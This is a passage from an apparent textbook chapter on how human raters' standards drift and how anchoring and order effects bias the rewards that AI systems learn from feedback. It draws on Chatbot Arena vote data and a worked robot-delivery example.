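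Park and Collins handle adaptation by separating what a user wants from how her body responds. Their program learns her preferences over outcomes, such as the energy she uses, and separately learns which outcomes each setting of the device produces. As she adapts, the same setting leads to different outcomes, so the program gives more weight to recent measurements when predicting outcomes. Her old comparisons between outcomes stay valid even if she would now rank the settings differently. In simulation, the weighting modestly reduced late prediction errors. They haven't yet tried the program on people.

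The simulated users complete 95% of their adaptation in 200 two-minute comparisons, or 400 minutes, which is slower than the 330-minute figure implies. The program needed only about 50 comparisons to predict moderately clear preferences with 90% accuracy. A user adapting at the simulated pace would be about half adapted by then, after 100 minutes.

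## Rising standards when people rate improving AI systems

Unlike an exoskeleton user, who eventually finishes adapting to the device, someone who rates AI systems may never finish, because the systems keep improving and her standards can rise with them. She would then give the same answer a lower rating each time she saw it. This is a case of *rating drift*, a gradual change in the ratings given to the same items.

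### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues looked for rising standards in the votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. A visitor can vote that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad.

The public log contains about 1.8 million such votes from 1 May 2023, just after the site added the "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were *frozen*, meaning that each was either a dated version that its vendor publishes as fixed or a model with public weights. They left out 23 model names that could refer to a changing product.

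They then compared each of the 2,231 pairs of models only with its own baseline, so that a change in which models the site showed would not be mistaken for a change in the voters.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, within pairs, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Without a regression, the share also rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. It went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with about five months between the early and late votes.

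But across the whole site, the share barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved enough over that period that one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. The better answers and harsher voting roughly cancelled out, just as Ruth's weekly average could stay flat while her standard rose.

The direction of the change is better established than its speed. At 1.71 points a month, the share for the same pairs should have risen by about 25 points over the period, but the month-by-month estimates show a rise of 17.8. In 2024, visitors cast 92% of all the votes, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the monthly rate mostly describes short stretches of that year. Chen and colleagues put the annual rate at about 21 points, while the month-by-month estimates suggest about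 14.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed about as common as before. Throughout 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, give or take 2 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, when the site had few votes and few models. The 2024 pattern resembles Ruth's ratings when her standard for clearance rose from 20 to 30 cm. Her scores dropped, but she still ranked the deliveries in the same order.

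### Harder prompts

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. LMSYS, which ran the site, had a language model tag every prompt for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, using the same criteria for all dates. When Chen and colleagues controlled for these tags and for language, code and mathematics, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. The rise was 1.30 points a month among easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, and it appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

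But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and seven tags describe a question only crudely. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much the tags would have to miss for the trend to come entirely from unrecorded differences. The recorded features of prompts and conversations account for about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, all the features together would have to account for 23% to explain the whole trend, which is a lot for single votes but not impossible.

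Prompts that recur often should give a cleaner comparison. The estimate for them is 1.61, but with so few votes the true figure could be from slightly below zero to about 3.5. Harder prompts therefore probably explain at most some of the rise.

### Models that get worse, and changes to the site

A fixed model can still give different answers if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its replies. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of answers from 40 models, and found that length stayed steady for only eight. Answers from one version of Llama 3 grew by 5.9% a month, while those from Claude 3 Sonnet shrank by 3.8%. Changes in users' prompts could also cause some of these changes in length.

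The rise was 1.16 points a month for pairs of models with steady answers, and 0.97 for steady dated versions alone, a little over half the main estimate. These pairs come from different periods, so changes in how companies ran the models may not explain the gap. But the gap does make the smaller figures safer to rely on.

A fault in one company's service also can't explain why so many models declined together. Of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes on pairs that didn't involve the model in question, the average fell to 0.19 (a later section discusses this correction). The shared rise rules out only causes specific to particular models, because harder prompts, new visitors or anything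 else that affected the whole site would produce the same result.

The site's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. A new layout could make people more likely to press a particular button. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the trend only within the stretches between changes. It was 2.61 points a month when they split the period at the large changes and 1.03 when they split it at all of them. The jumps at the large changes were no bigger on average than jumps at arbitrary dates. The test relies on the dates when programmers changed the code, which may differ from the dates when visitors saw the new page.

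In the last week of the log, which began on 7 August 2024, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the rejection rate on the same pairs made an unexplained jump of 8.7 points. A whole population's standards are unlikely to change that much overnight, so the site probably had different voters that week or changed in some other way. Excluding that week, the overall rise falls to 1.56 points a month.

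### A changing crowd of voters

If early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones sceptics, rejections would rise even if nobody's standards had changed. To test this, Chen and colleagues used the identifier attached to each vote in the log to compare each voter's ratings over time. The 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month make up 6% of all identifiers but account for 29% of the votes. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly more than in the sample as a whole.

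A stricter test used only cases in which the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Across 11,642 votes from 1,292 identifiers, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a plausible range of about 1.0 to 3.6. This supports the first result but does not show that the true rise is larger.

Part of the change may come from experience on the site. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier votes, the rise within identifiers shrank from 1.90 to 1.50. Newcomers had no such experience, but each month's newcomers were still 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

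The reliability of these figures depends on the identifier, which is based on a network address rather than an account. Hundreds of people at a university may share one address, and someone who votes at home and at work has two. The test can therefore show that the rise didn't come entirely from new addresses replacing old ones, but not that a particular person became harsher, because the people using an address may have changed.

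The strictest test is probably the most exposed to this problem. Because the site chooses which models to show, a visitor usually has to vote many times to see the same pair twice, a month apart, and shared addresses collect many votes. After dropping the most active 1% of identifiers, the rise in the larger test was 1.83, which is reassuring, but several people can still share a moderately busy address. A "newcomer" may also be a regular visitor with a new address from their internet provider.

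The log also leaves out the answers that people read without voting on. A visitor might vote on every answer in her first week and later vote only when an answer annoys her. Her votes would grow harsher even though her standard stayed the same. A panel of known people who, at regular intervals, rated every answer they saw would avoid both problems.

### Do better systems cause the rise?

Chen and colleagues explain the rise in standards with *adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to the theory, people judge something against a reference level formed from everything of its kind that they have experienced. As AI improves, the reference level rises, so an unchanged model looks worse. This would explain why newcomers were harsher, since they could have used better AI elsewhere. It also fits the finding that seeing a strong model didn't make voters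 harsher in their next comparison.

The timing fits the theory but can't confirm it. The average strength of the site's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, with a 0.99 correlation with time, so anything else that grew steadily would fit just as well. For instance, people may have become familiar with language models' typical mistakes, or started using the models for more important work.

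Although new models arrive suddenly, their effect is hard to separate from slower influences. Rejections jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on Chatbot Arena, but fell by 1.3 points after GPT-4 Turbo. The largest jump, on 7 August, coincided with the surge in traffic. If standards adapt slowly, a single release would have no clear immediate effect on rejections. Many voters may also have used each model elsewhere before it reached Chatbot Arena.

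Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would directly test whether using better AI raises people's standards, because the experimenter would decide who uses the stronger AI. Everyone would then rate the same saved pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair and saying whether each is acceptable. If it does, those who used the stronger AI should accept fewer answers than the others but choose the same answer as better in each pair. A later follow-up would show how long any effect lasts.

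Other markets could provide less direct evidence. If Chen and colleagues are right, ratings of unchanged products should fall fastest where new products improve fastest, and the rise in standards should level off if progress slows. The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether voters have kept getting harsher since.

For the frozen models on Chatbot Arena, any such rise in standards is exogenous drift. A rise in Ruth's standards would be endogenous, because the better deliveries she gets used to come from the robot she is training. The Arena results make such a rise plausible, but testing for it would require a yoked learner, like the neighbour's robot that never gets better.

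### Falling ratings for ordinary products

Ratings of an unchanged product in online shops also tend to fall. The usual explanation is that different people are rating it. In the research that Chen and colleagues review, early buyers like a product more than later buyers do, and existing reviews influence whether people post their own.

Shops can seldom tell whether a reviewer's standards change, because most people review a product once. Chatbot Arena has repeated votes, and voters can't see the models' names or anyone else's verdict before voting. Standards rose among votes from the same identifier, which suggests that a stable group of raters would also give falling scores. But newcomers became harsher too and may differ from earlier arrivals in other ways, so a change in who votes could still contribute.

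Drift can also make ratings more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online labour market where workers' average scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. A company that assumed its raters became stricter each month could therefore adjust their scores in the wrong direction.

### What developers report about successive rounds

Developers who train language models on human judgements go through several rounds, each with a better model, so their raters' standards are likely to rise too. The developers publish little about this. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, no open model as of 2026 had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Most of what developers do publish concerns comparisons.

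Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Over 14 batches, "negligibly better/unsure" votes became more common as the answers improved. Such votes are also harder to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

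For its next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts harder as the model improved. It did not train on pairs of answers that raters had found similar. Harder prompts help keep the answers distinguishable, but they mean that raters judge different work in later rounds than in earlier ones. Meta also gave raters feedback on their judgements, which may have changed how they judged.

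*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch, but only 56–58% in the next three batches, where chance is 50%. When raters had chatted with the model live instead of reading finished conversations, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%.

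The reward model more likely failed because the conversations and kinds of answer were new than because raters had changed their minds within weeks. Later reward models trained on all the batches did well on the new ones without getting worse on the old. If raters had reversed their preferences, the old and new labels would have conflicted, and accuracy on the old batches would probably have dropped. Nie and colleagues attribute the consistency to keeping the instructions to raters almost constant. These results don't show whether the raters' standard moved, because raters can become stricter without changing which answers they prefer.

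The company also changed its raters' judgements on purpose. Version 12 used far too many emoji, so Nie and colleagues adjusted the instructions to raters and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer. Here the learner's behaviour changed the human signal through the company's response, not through the raters' own experience.

Raters on this project also marked whether an answer was "templated", meaning it repeated a pattern found in many other answers. The models overused phrases such as "mind blown". A rater who has seen that phrase for weeks will probably mark more answers as templated than a newcomer would, even if she cares no more about originality, because this flaw is visible only after reading many of the model's answers.

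### A higher standard or a closer choice

Raters find it harder to choose between two answers when both are good, even if their standard stays the same. Suppose Ruth wants the mug to pass at least 20 cm from the laptop, and each extra 10 cm of clearance adds 1 to her reward. Early in training she compares a pass at 5 cm with one at 25 cm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the wider pass 88% of the time. Later, with her standard still at 20 cm, she compares passes at 38 and 40 cm, both well above it, and picks the wider one only 55% of the time.

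If her standard rose to 45 cm instead, she would reject both of the later passes but would still pick the wider one 55% of the time.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect among people who judged long answers from AI research systems. Raters agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the analysis included only one good, one middling and one poor system. The two results cover different sets of systems from the same study, so a gradual rise in standards can't easily explain the difference.

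Raters also sometimes reverse their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight, though with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance. About a third of the choices reversed in three days, too short a time for much progress in AI to raise anyone's expectations. Developers who see raters reverse old choices after several months need to allow for at least this much noise.

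The two effects should leave different traces, provided that the developer saves some old answers and has raters judge them again.

| What the developer measures | If the standard rises | If new answers get closer in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections of saved answers | Rise | Stay the same |
| Choices between saved answers | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| "Hardly any difference" votes on new answers | Stay the same | Rise |
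| Agreement between raters on new answers | Changes little | Falls |

The Arena votes fit the middle column, although the site saved the models and not the answers. The increase in unsure votes in *Llama 2* fits the right-hand column. Both effects probably occur together in a long training project, so the average score and agreement may fall in the same month for different reasons.

Labels for the strength of a preference are harder to interpret, because "significantly better" is a judgement against a standard. Chen and colleagues mention *range-frequency theory*, which holds that the label people give something depends on where it falls among the things they have recently seen. A rater who has spent months comparing nearly equal answers may start to call a modest difference significant. She would still choose the same answers, but a developer who trains only on strong preferences, as Meta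 did for Llama 3, would include pairs that she would once have marked as similar.

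## Anchoring and order effects in human ratings

A rater's scores can also change within minutes, depending on what she has just seen. *Contrast* makes an item look worse after a good example and better after a bad one. With *assimilation*, a good example raises the next item's score and a bad one lowers it. Assimilation is a form of *anchoring*, which is the shift of a judgement towards any example or number the rater has already seen, such as a score that a program suggests.

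| | Order effects | Months-long drift |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | One item to the next, or one sitting | Weeks or months |
| Direction | Up or down, depending on what came before | Usually the same for every item |
| After a break | Should fade | Remains |

If Ruth scored the same saved clip at the start and end of every session, order effects or tiredness would appear as differences within a session, and drift would appear as changes in her first scores from week to week. Order effects can't easily explain the rise in rejections on Chatbot Arena, because the rise appeared even in newcomers' first recorded votes.

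### An irrelevant number and a crowded scale

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

Contrast follows from *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. In this theory, a judgement J is a compromise between two ways of placing an item among the others the judge has in mind:

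J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item to the best. F is the share of the other items that the item beats. The weight w is often about a half.

Suppose Ruth watches five deliveries and then scores one that passes 30 cm from the laptop. She cares only about clearance, and w is 0.5. Her score, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 1 + 4J.

| | After a weak run (10, 12, 15, 18 and 40 cm) | After a strong run (10, 32, 35, 38 and 40 cm) |
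|---|---|---|
| R | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score for the 30 cm pass | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Both runs go from 10 to 40 cm, so R is the same. The 30 cm pass scores lower in the strong run because it is wider than only one of the five other passes there, compared with four in the weak run. Within either run, a wider pass always gets a higher score, so Ruth's ranking is sensible, but the ranking can be wrong when scores from the two runs are combined. By the same formula, the 32 cm pass in the strong run gets 3.3, which is less than the 30 cm pass got in the weak run, so a learner that takes the scores literally will conclude that 30 cm is better than 32 cm.

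Contrast may also explain some of the praise that people gave the virtual dog for its detour after two bad rounds.

Order can affect even a careful judge's ratings, because she has to learn what the scale covers. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment that isolates this problem. Online workers saw five or ten circles one at a time and estimated each circle's size rank within the full set, without being able to go back. A worker's best estimate for the first circle is the middle rank, even if it is the largest. If the largest of ten circles comes first, its expected rank from the bottom, given what the worker knows, is 5.5. If it comes fifth, its expected rank is 9.2, and if it comes last, its rank is certain to be 10. A rater new to a project faces the same uncertainty about how good the outputs will get.

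### Sequence effects in annotation

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for order effects in three crowdsourced datasets by measuring autocorrelation, the correlation between a rater's successive judgements. If items arrive in random order, the quality of one doesn't predict the quality of the next, so any such correlation has to come from the rater. A positive correlation suggests assimilation and a negative one suggests contrast.

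Mathur and colleagues found clear evidence of both positive and negative correlations between successive ratings. The positive correlations are harder to interpret, because a rater who is generous for an hour and strict for the next would also produce them. The negative ones could come from a rater who feels that a bad item is due after three good ones.

Later work found order effects in other kinds of judgement. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* reports that when people checked tweets for hate speech and offensive language, their judgements changed with the order in which they saw the tweets. The layout of the questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier research in which people who answered both questions on one screen marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. The results differed significantly when the researchers split the questions over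 two screens.

Earlier items can still influence ratings of later ones when the order is shuffled. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compares emotion ratings of audio clips in random order and in context, and assumes that recently heard clips affect raters in both cases. Shuffling can give each rater a different sequence, so that no clip always follows the same other clip.

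In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each in a different random order. Their scores correlated only moderately, at 0.53 to 0.63. One rater later described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, she felt she had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have. Gailit and colleagues suggest that the different orders may explain part of the disagreement, but they didn't measure how much.

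Two of the three raters scored 250 of the texts again after four months. They recognised a few but didn't remember their scores. Their new scores correlated 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones, and 0.68 with each other's. The researchers had chosen 220 of the texts because one person's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, so many of the old scores were outliers. These correlations therefore don't show that the raters had converged, because new scores would tend to lie closer together even if the raters hadn't changed.

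### Anchoring on a machine's suggestion

Some projects show raters a program's answer before they give their own. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They had 21 students sort tweets by the attitude they expressed toward government pandemic measures. One group worked unaided. A second saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. A third saw the same kind of suggestions in the first round, and in the second round the model kept retraining on each student's own labels.

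On tweets that experts had also labelled, the unaided students were right 71% of the time, the second group 91% and the third 83%. These figures make the suggestions look more helpful than they would be on new tweets, because the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. The suggestions were right at least 94% of the time on the test tweets, compared with 68% on a held-out sample in an earlier test. The results therefore show that students benefit from very good suggestions, but provide little evidence about how they would cope with poor ones.

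On average, students did not seem to trust the program more as they used it. The second group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the third group accepted 68% and then 69%. Students differed more once the suggestions adapted to each of them. One student accepted fewer than before, while the student whose model had changed least accepted the most. Beck and colleagues had also removed one student who accepted almost every suggestion in under a second, which is the most worrying behaviour. Each student labelled only 200 tweets, so trust might still build up over months of work.

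Experts also shift their estimates towards a program's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with the program's estimate on the screen. Their final estimates were roughly 0.55 times their own first estimate plus 0.44 times the program's. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw the program's estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%.

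That much weight on advice isn't necessarily a bias, since giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally reasonable, and the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Poor advice also pulled the estimates towards it, though less strongly, which is a better sign of bias. One kind of DNA test uses a threshold of 25%. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (7%) moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice, while 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side after correct advice.

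Part of the 0.44 shift toward the program's figures might have appeared without any advice. The first estimates contained random error, so after an unusually bad first estimate, a second unaided one would tend to be closer to the truth, and the program's figures often lay near the truth too. Comparing these results with those of a group that estimated twice without help would show how much of the shift the program caused.

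Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under a ten-second countdown, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. More experienced professionals relied on the program less, and people relied on it more when they felt confident in the estimates they made with its help. The study didn't measure trust over time, and neither study shows that reliance grows as a system proves reliable. The idea that time pressure increases reliance is better supported.

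### A rater's state

The work itself could also change how raters judge. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They suspect that people who work for long periods under strain, for instance reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice.

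This hypothesis is untested, and the audit is only a plan. Evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little from people who compare answers. The audit would give a model 200 prompts about traumatic events, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal. Programs would then measure, for example, how early each answer validates the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should appear mainly in answers about distress, whereas a generally friendlier model would be warmer in all its answers.

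The audit examines models, so it can't show what happened to their raters. The planned pilot compares three successive versions of an open model called Tulu 3. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the new answers in Tulu 3's preference-training stage, so a positive result would be stronger evidence about GPT-4o than about tired or distressed people. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to follow individual raters as they read more distressing material, which requires records that companies keep private.

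Ordinary tiredness may matter less than expected. *Cascading Biases* (2022) checked whether online workers who wrote test questions took more shortcuts, such as rushing or putting in little effort, as they went on. The correlations between shortcut-taking and the number of items a worker had already done were between −0.09 and 0.02, and none was significant. These are averages over workers, so some may have tired while others improved.

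### Ratings made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt about whether raters have a preference before someone asks for it. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no opinion behind it, given because the form requires one. Both are probably easier to influence than a settled view. Survey researchers have long found that wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

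One rater in their data scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help sabotaging a reactor. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The set of prompts was small, and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent.

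Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as less harmful by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency shifts the verdicts in a particular direction.

The 18.6% figure warrants caution. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters per prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11, but the appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. With only five raters, some verdicts could also change by chance, so it would help to know how many change when the same number of raters is removed at random.

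The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem because it doesn't use repeated items. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who thinks that requests about privacy range from harmless to terrible will count as inconsistent, even if she would give the same scores again. Removing such raters could remove a considered, more permissive view along with the noise. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

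### When averaging works

The usual reply is that inconsistent ratings average out. If each rating differs from the rater's typical view by 20 points in a random direction, the average of 100 independent ratings is off by only about 2. Inconsistent choices can also reflect a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A.

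Collecting more ratings does not remove errors that share a direction. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, if a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

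Shared conditions also make the average less precise than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1. Their ratings then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Adding raters to the same groups would help little and adding many separate groups would help more, but neither would remove a shift that all the raters shared.

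The same reasoning applies to contrast. If each rater sees the answers in a different random order, an answer follows a strong one for some raters and a weak one for others, so the effects largely cancel, which they don't when everyone sees the same order.

### Outputs that improve from batch to batch

In a training run, the order is never random, because the learner's weaker outputs come before its stronger ones. Suppose Ruth's first batch contains passes at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 cm, and a later batch contains passes at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 cm. If she judges each batch only against itself, range-frequency theory predicts scores of 1 to 5 both times. The 30 cm pass gets a 5 in the first batch and a 1 in the later one, and both batches average 3, so the scores don't show the robot's progress. If she had judged all ten passes together, the averages would have been about 2 and 4.

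Real raters probably fall between these extremes, since they remember something of earlier batches. Contrast would then make the first outputs of a better batch look especially good, and scores would fall as the rater got used to the higher quality. Assimilation would hold the first scores down, and scores would rise as the rater adjusted. Shuffling within a batch spreads these errors evenly over its outputs, but it can't put two batches on the same scale. Showing old and new outputs side by side can help with that.

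Comparisons between two outputs from the same batch are safer, because range-frequency theory predicts that their order won't change. But choices get harder as the outputs get closer in quality, so raters will probably make more of their choices up on the spot. Random choices would only slow learning, but if most raters fall back on the same cue, such as length or a warm tone, the learner will learn to favor that cue.

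Suggested scores carry a particular risk when the learner improves. A program that predicts Ruth's scores has learned from earlier, weaker deliveries, so it may badly underrate a new method, such as sliding the mug on a tray. If it shows her a 2 for a delivery she would have given a 5, and she weighs the suggestion as the pathologists did, she will enter about 3.7, and the robot will underestimate how much she likes the tray.

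## How a shifting signal misleads reward inference

Ruth's standard, her expectations of the robot and the deliveries she has just seen can all change a score when the delivery itself is the same. If the robot learns a reward from such scores, the reward can come out wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Ruth's signal depends on something besides the item she is judging.
2. That something moves together with the robot's policy.
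3. The learning method fits one fixed reward to all her signals.

If all three hold, the fitted reward is *biased*, meaning it errs in a consistent direction instead of scattering around the truth. This is a case of *confounding*, in which a quantity the method leaves out changes along with one it measures, so the method mixes up their effects.

Suppose the ignored quantity is Ruth's standard. With q(x) for the quality of a delivery x and b_t for her standard in round t of training, her score is

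h = q(x) − b_t + noise

A method that ignores b_t gives each kind of delivery its average score, so

fitted reward of x = q(x) − (average standard over the times x appeared)

An improving robot makes most of its best deliveries in late rounds, when the standard is highest, so the method subtracts the most from their estimated reward. If every kind of delivery appeared equally often in every round, the method would subtract the same amount from all of them and still rank them correctly.

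### Five rounds of ratings

Suppose the robot's typical delivery improves by one point of quality per round, and Ruth scores on an open-ended scale.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rating if the standard rises 0.8 a round | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Rating if the standard rises 1.1 a round | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the middle row, the ratings rise by 0.8 while quality rises by 4, so they show only a fifth of the gain. In the bottom row, the ratings fall as quality rises, and a robot that relied on the ratings would go back to its first-round deliveries. This happens whenever the standard rises faster than quality. If the standard instead fell by 0.8 a round, the ratings would climb from 1 to 8.2 and overstate the gain.

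Understating a gain can do harm even when the behaviours are still ranked correctly, because learners weigh reward against other things. Developers of language models, for example, usually subtract a penalty when the model strays from its starting behaviour. If the penalty for the fifth-round behaviour is 1, a gain of 4 outweighs it, but the same gain understated as 0.8 does not.

Ratings can also mislead the robot, even when Ruth ranks every delivery correctly at the time. Suppose she gives wide passes a 5 and close passes a 4 in the first round, but her standard then rises and she gives them a 3 and a 2 in the second. The robot makes 100 deliveries a round and passes wide in 10 of them in the first round and 90 in the second. Over both rounds, close passes average 3.8 and wide ones 3.2, even though she scored wide passes one point higher in each round. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's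 paradox.

### Do the premises hold?

The dog experiment is good evidence that scores depend on more than the action, since the same step drew praise or criticism depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. Such influences don't average out like noise if they push scores in the same direction. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) models a rating as the true reward plus the rater's bias, and notes that if the bias has an unknown, nonzero average, nobody can recover the true reward exactly.

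The same paper suggests a better objection, that a real person's bias shouldn't stop her from identifying the best action on average, so her ratings may still lead to the best policy. This is persuasive for scores from a single sitting, but it fails for the 200 deliveries above, where Ruth identified the better pass every time and the pooled scores still ranked the passes incorrectly.

The premise that the influence moves with the policy does not require the robot to cause the change. If Ruth's standard rises because she has seen a friend's better robot, and her own robot improves over the same weeks, her pooled ratings are just as misleading as if her own robot had raised it. The premise fails when a change affects good and bad deliveries equally. For example, tiredness that returns every evening lowers all scores alike, as long as each evening brings a similar mix of deliveries.

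The policy also determines which clips people compare. This effect is easy to mistake for confounding, which requires the person's judgement to change as well. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *REBEL* that earlier methods ignore the policy's effect on the clips when they fit the reward. Their remedy is to penalise rewards under which the robot's own best policy would earn a lot. But they model the person with the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for changes in her judgement. If her judgement stays the same, a changing mix of clips leaves some behaviour with few comparisons, and collecting more there would fix the problem.

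Instead of inferring only a fixed reward, a method could also learn the person's bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on demonstrators with various biases, with mixed results. In some cases without random noise, the learner did better by assuming that the demonstrator was optimal. This was probably because a biased demonstrator still ended up at the best location, which was nearly all the learner needed to know. A shifting standard is harder to learn than a constant bias because each round adds another unknown.

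Even if all three premises hold, the resulting error may be small. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), a slightly wrong model of the person can make the inferred reward arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but under some assumptions the error should be small on average. A standard that rose by only 0.1 a round would hide just a tenth of the robot's progress. However, an average over many possible mistakes is a poor guide to the effect of a mistake that grows with quality, and some mistakes about people can prevent nearly all learning. For example, Giles and Chan's observer learned almost nothing when it mistook a novice for an expert.

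On Chatbot Arena, the share of rejections barely moved while the models improved greatly, which gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In the five-round example, this corresponds to people's standard rising by about one point a round, the border between understating progress and making it look like decline. Harder questions may also have helped keep the rejection rate steady on Chatbot Arena.

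### What comparisons cancel

When Ruth compares two deliveries in the same sitting, her standard drops out:

(q(i) − b_t) − (q(j) − b_t) = q(i) − q(j)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two deliveries differ by one point, she picks the better one 73% of the time in both the first round and the fifth, however fast her standard rises. This would explain why Arena's voters rejected more and more answers in 2024 but chose the stronger model as often as before.

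The cancellation is exact only if the voter has to choose an answer. Chen and colleagues note that when voters can reject both answers, a higher threshold changes which pairs end in a choice. Suppose a stronger model wins 70% of the choices on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so it wins 65% overall. If a higher threshold turns half of the choices on hard questions into rejections and leaves both win rates unchanged, the overall share rises to about 67%, although no voter has changed her mind about which answer is better.

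Comparisons within rounds also can't show how much the robot improved between rounds, because they determine only the differences in reward within each round. Ruth's choices would fit a typical fifth-round delivery that was 4 points better than the typical first-round one, equally good, or 4 points worse.

A pair with a delivery from each round can link the rounds if Ruth judges it at a single time. So can a delivery that appears in comparisons in both rounds. The links can form a chain from round one to round two to round three and so on, but a round outside the chain can't be placed on the common scale.

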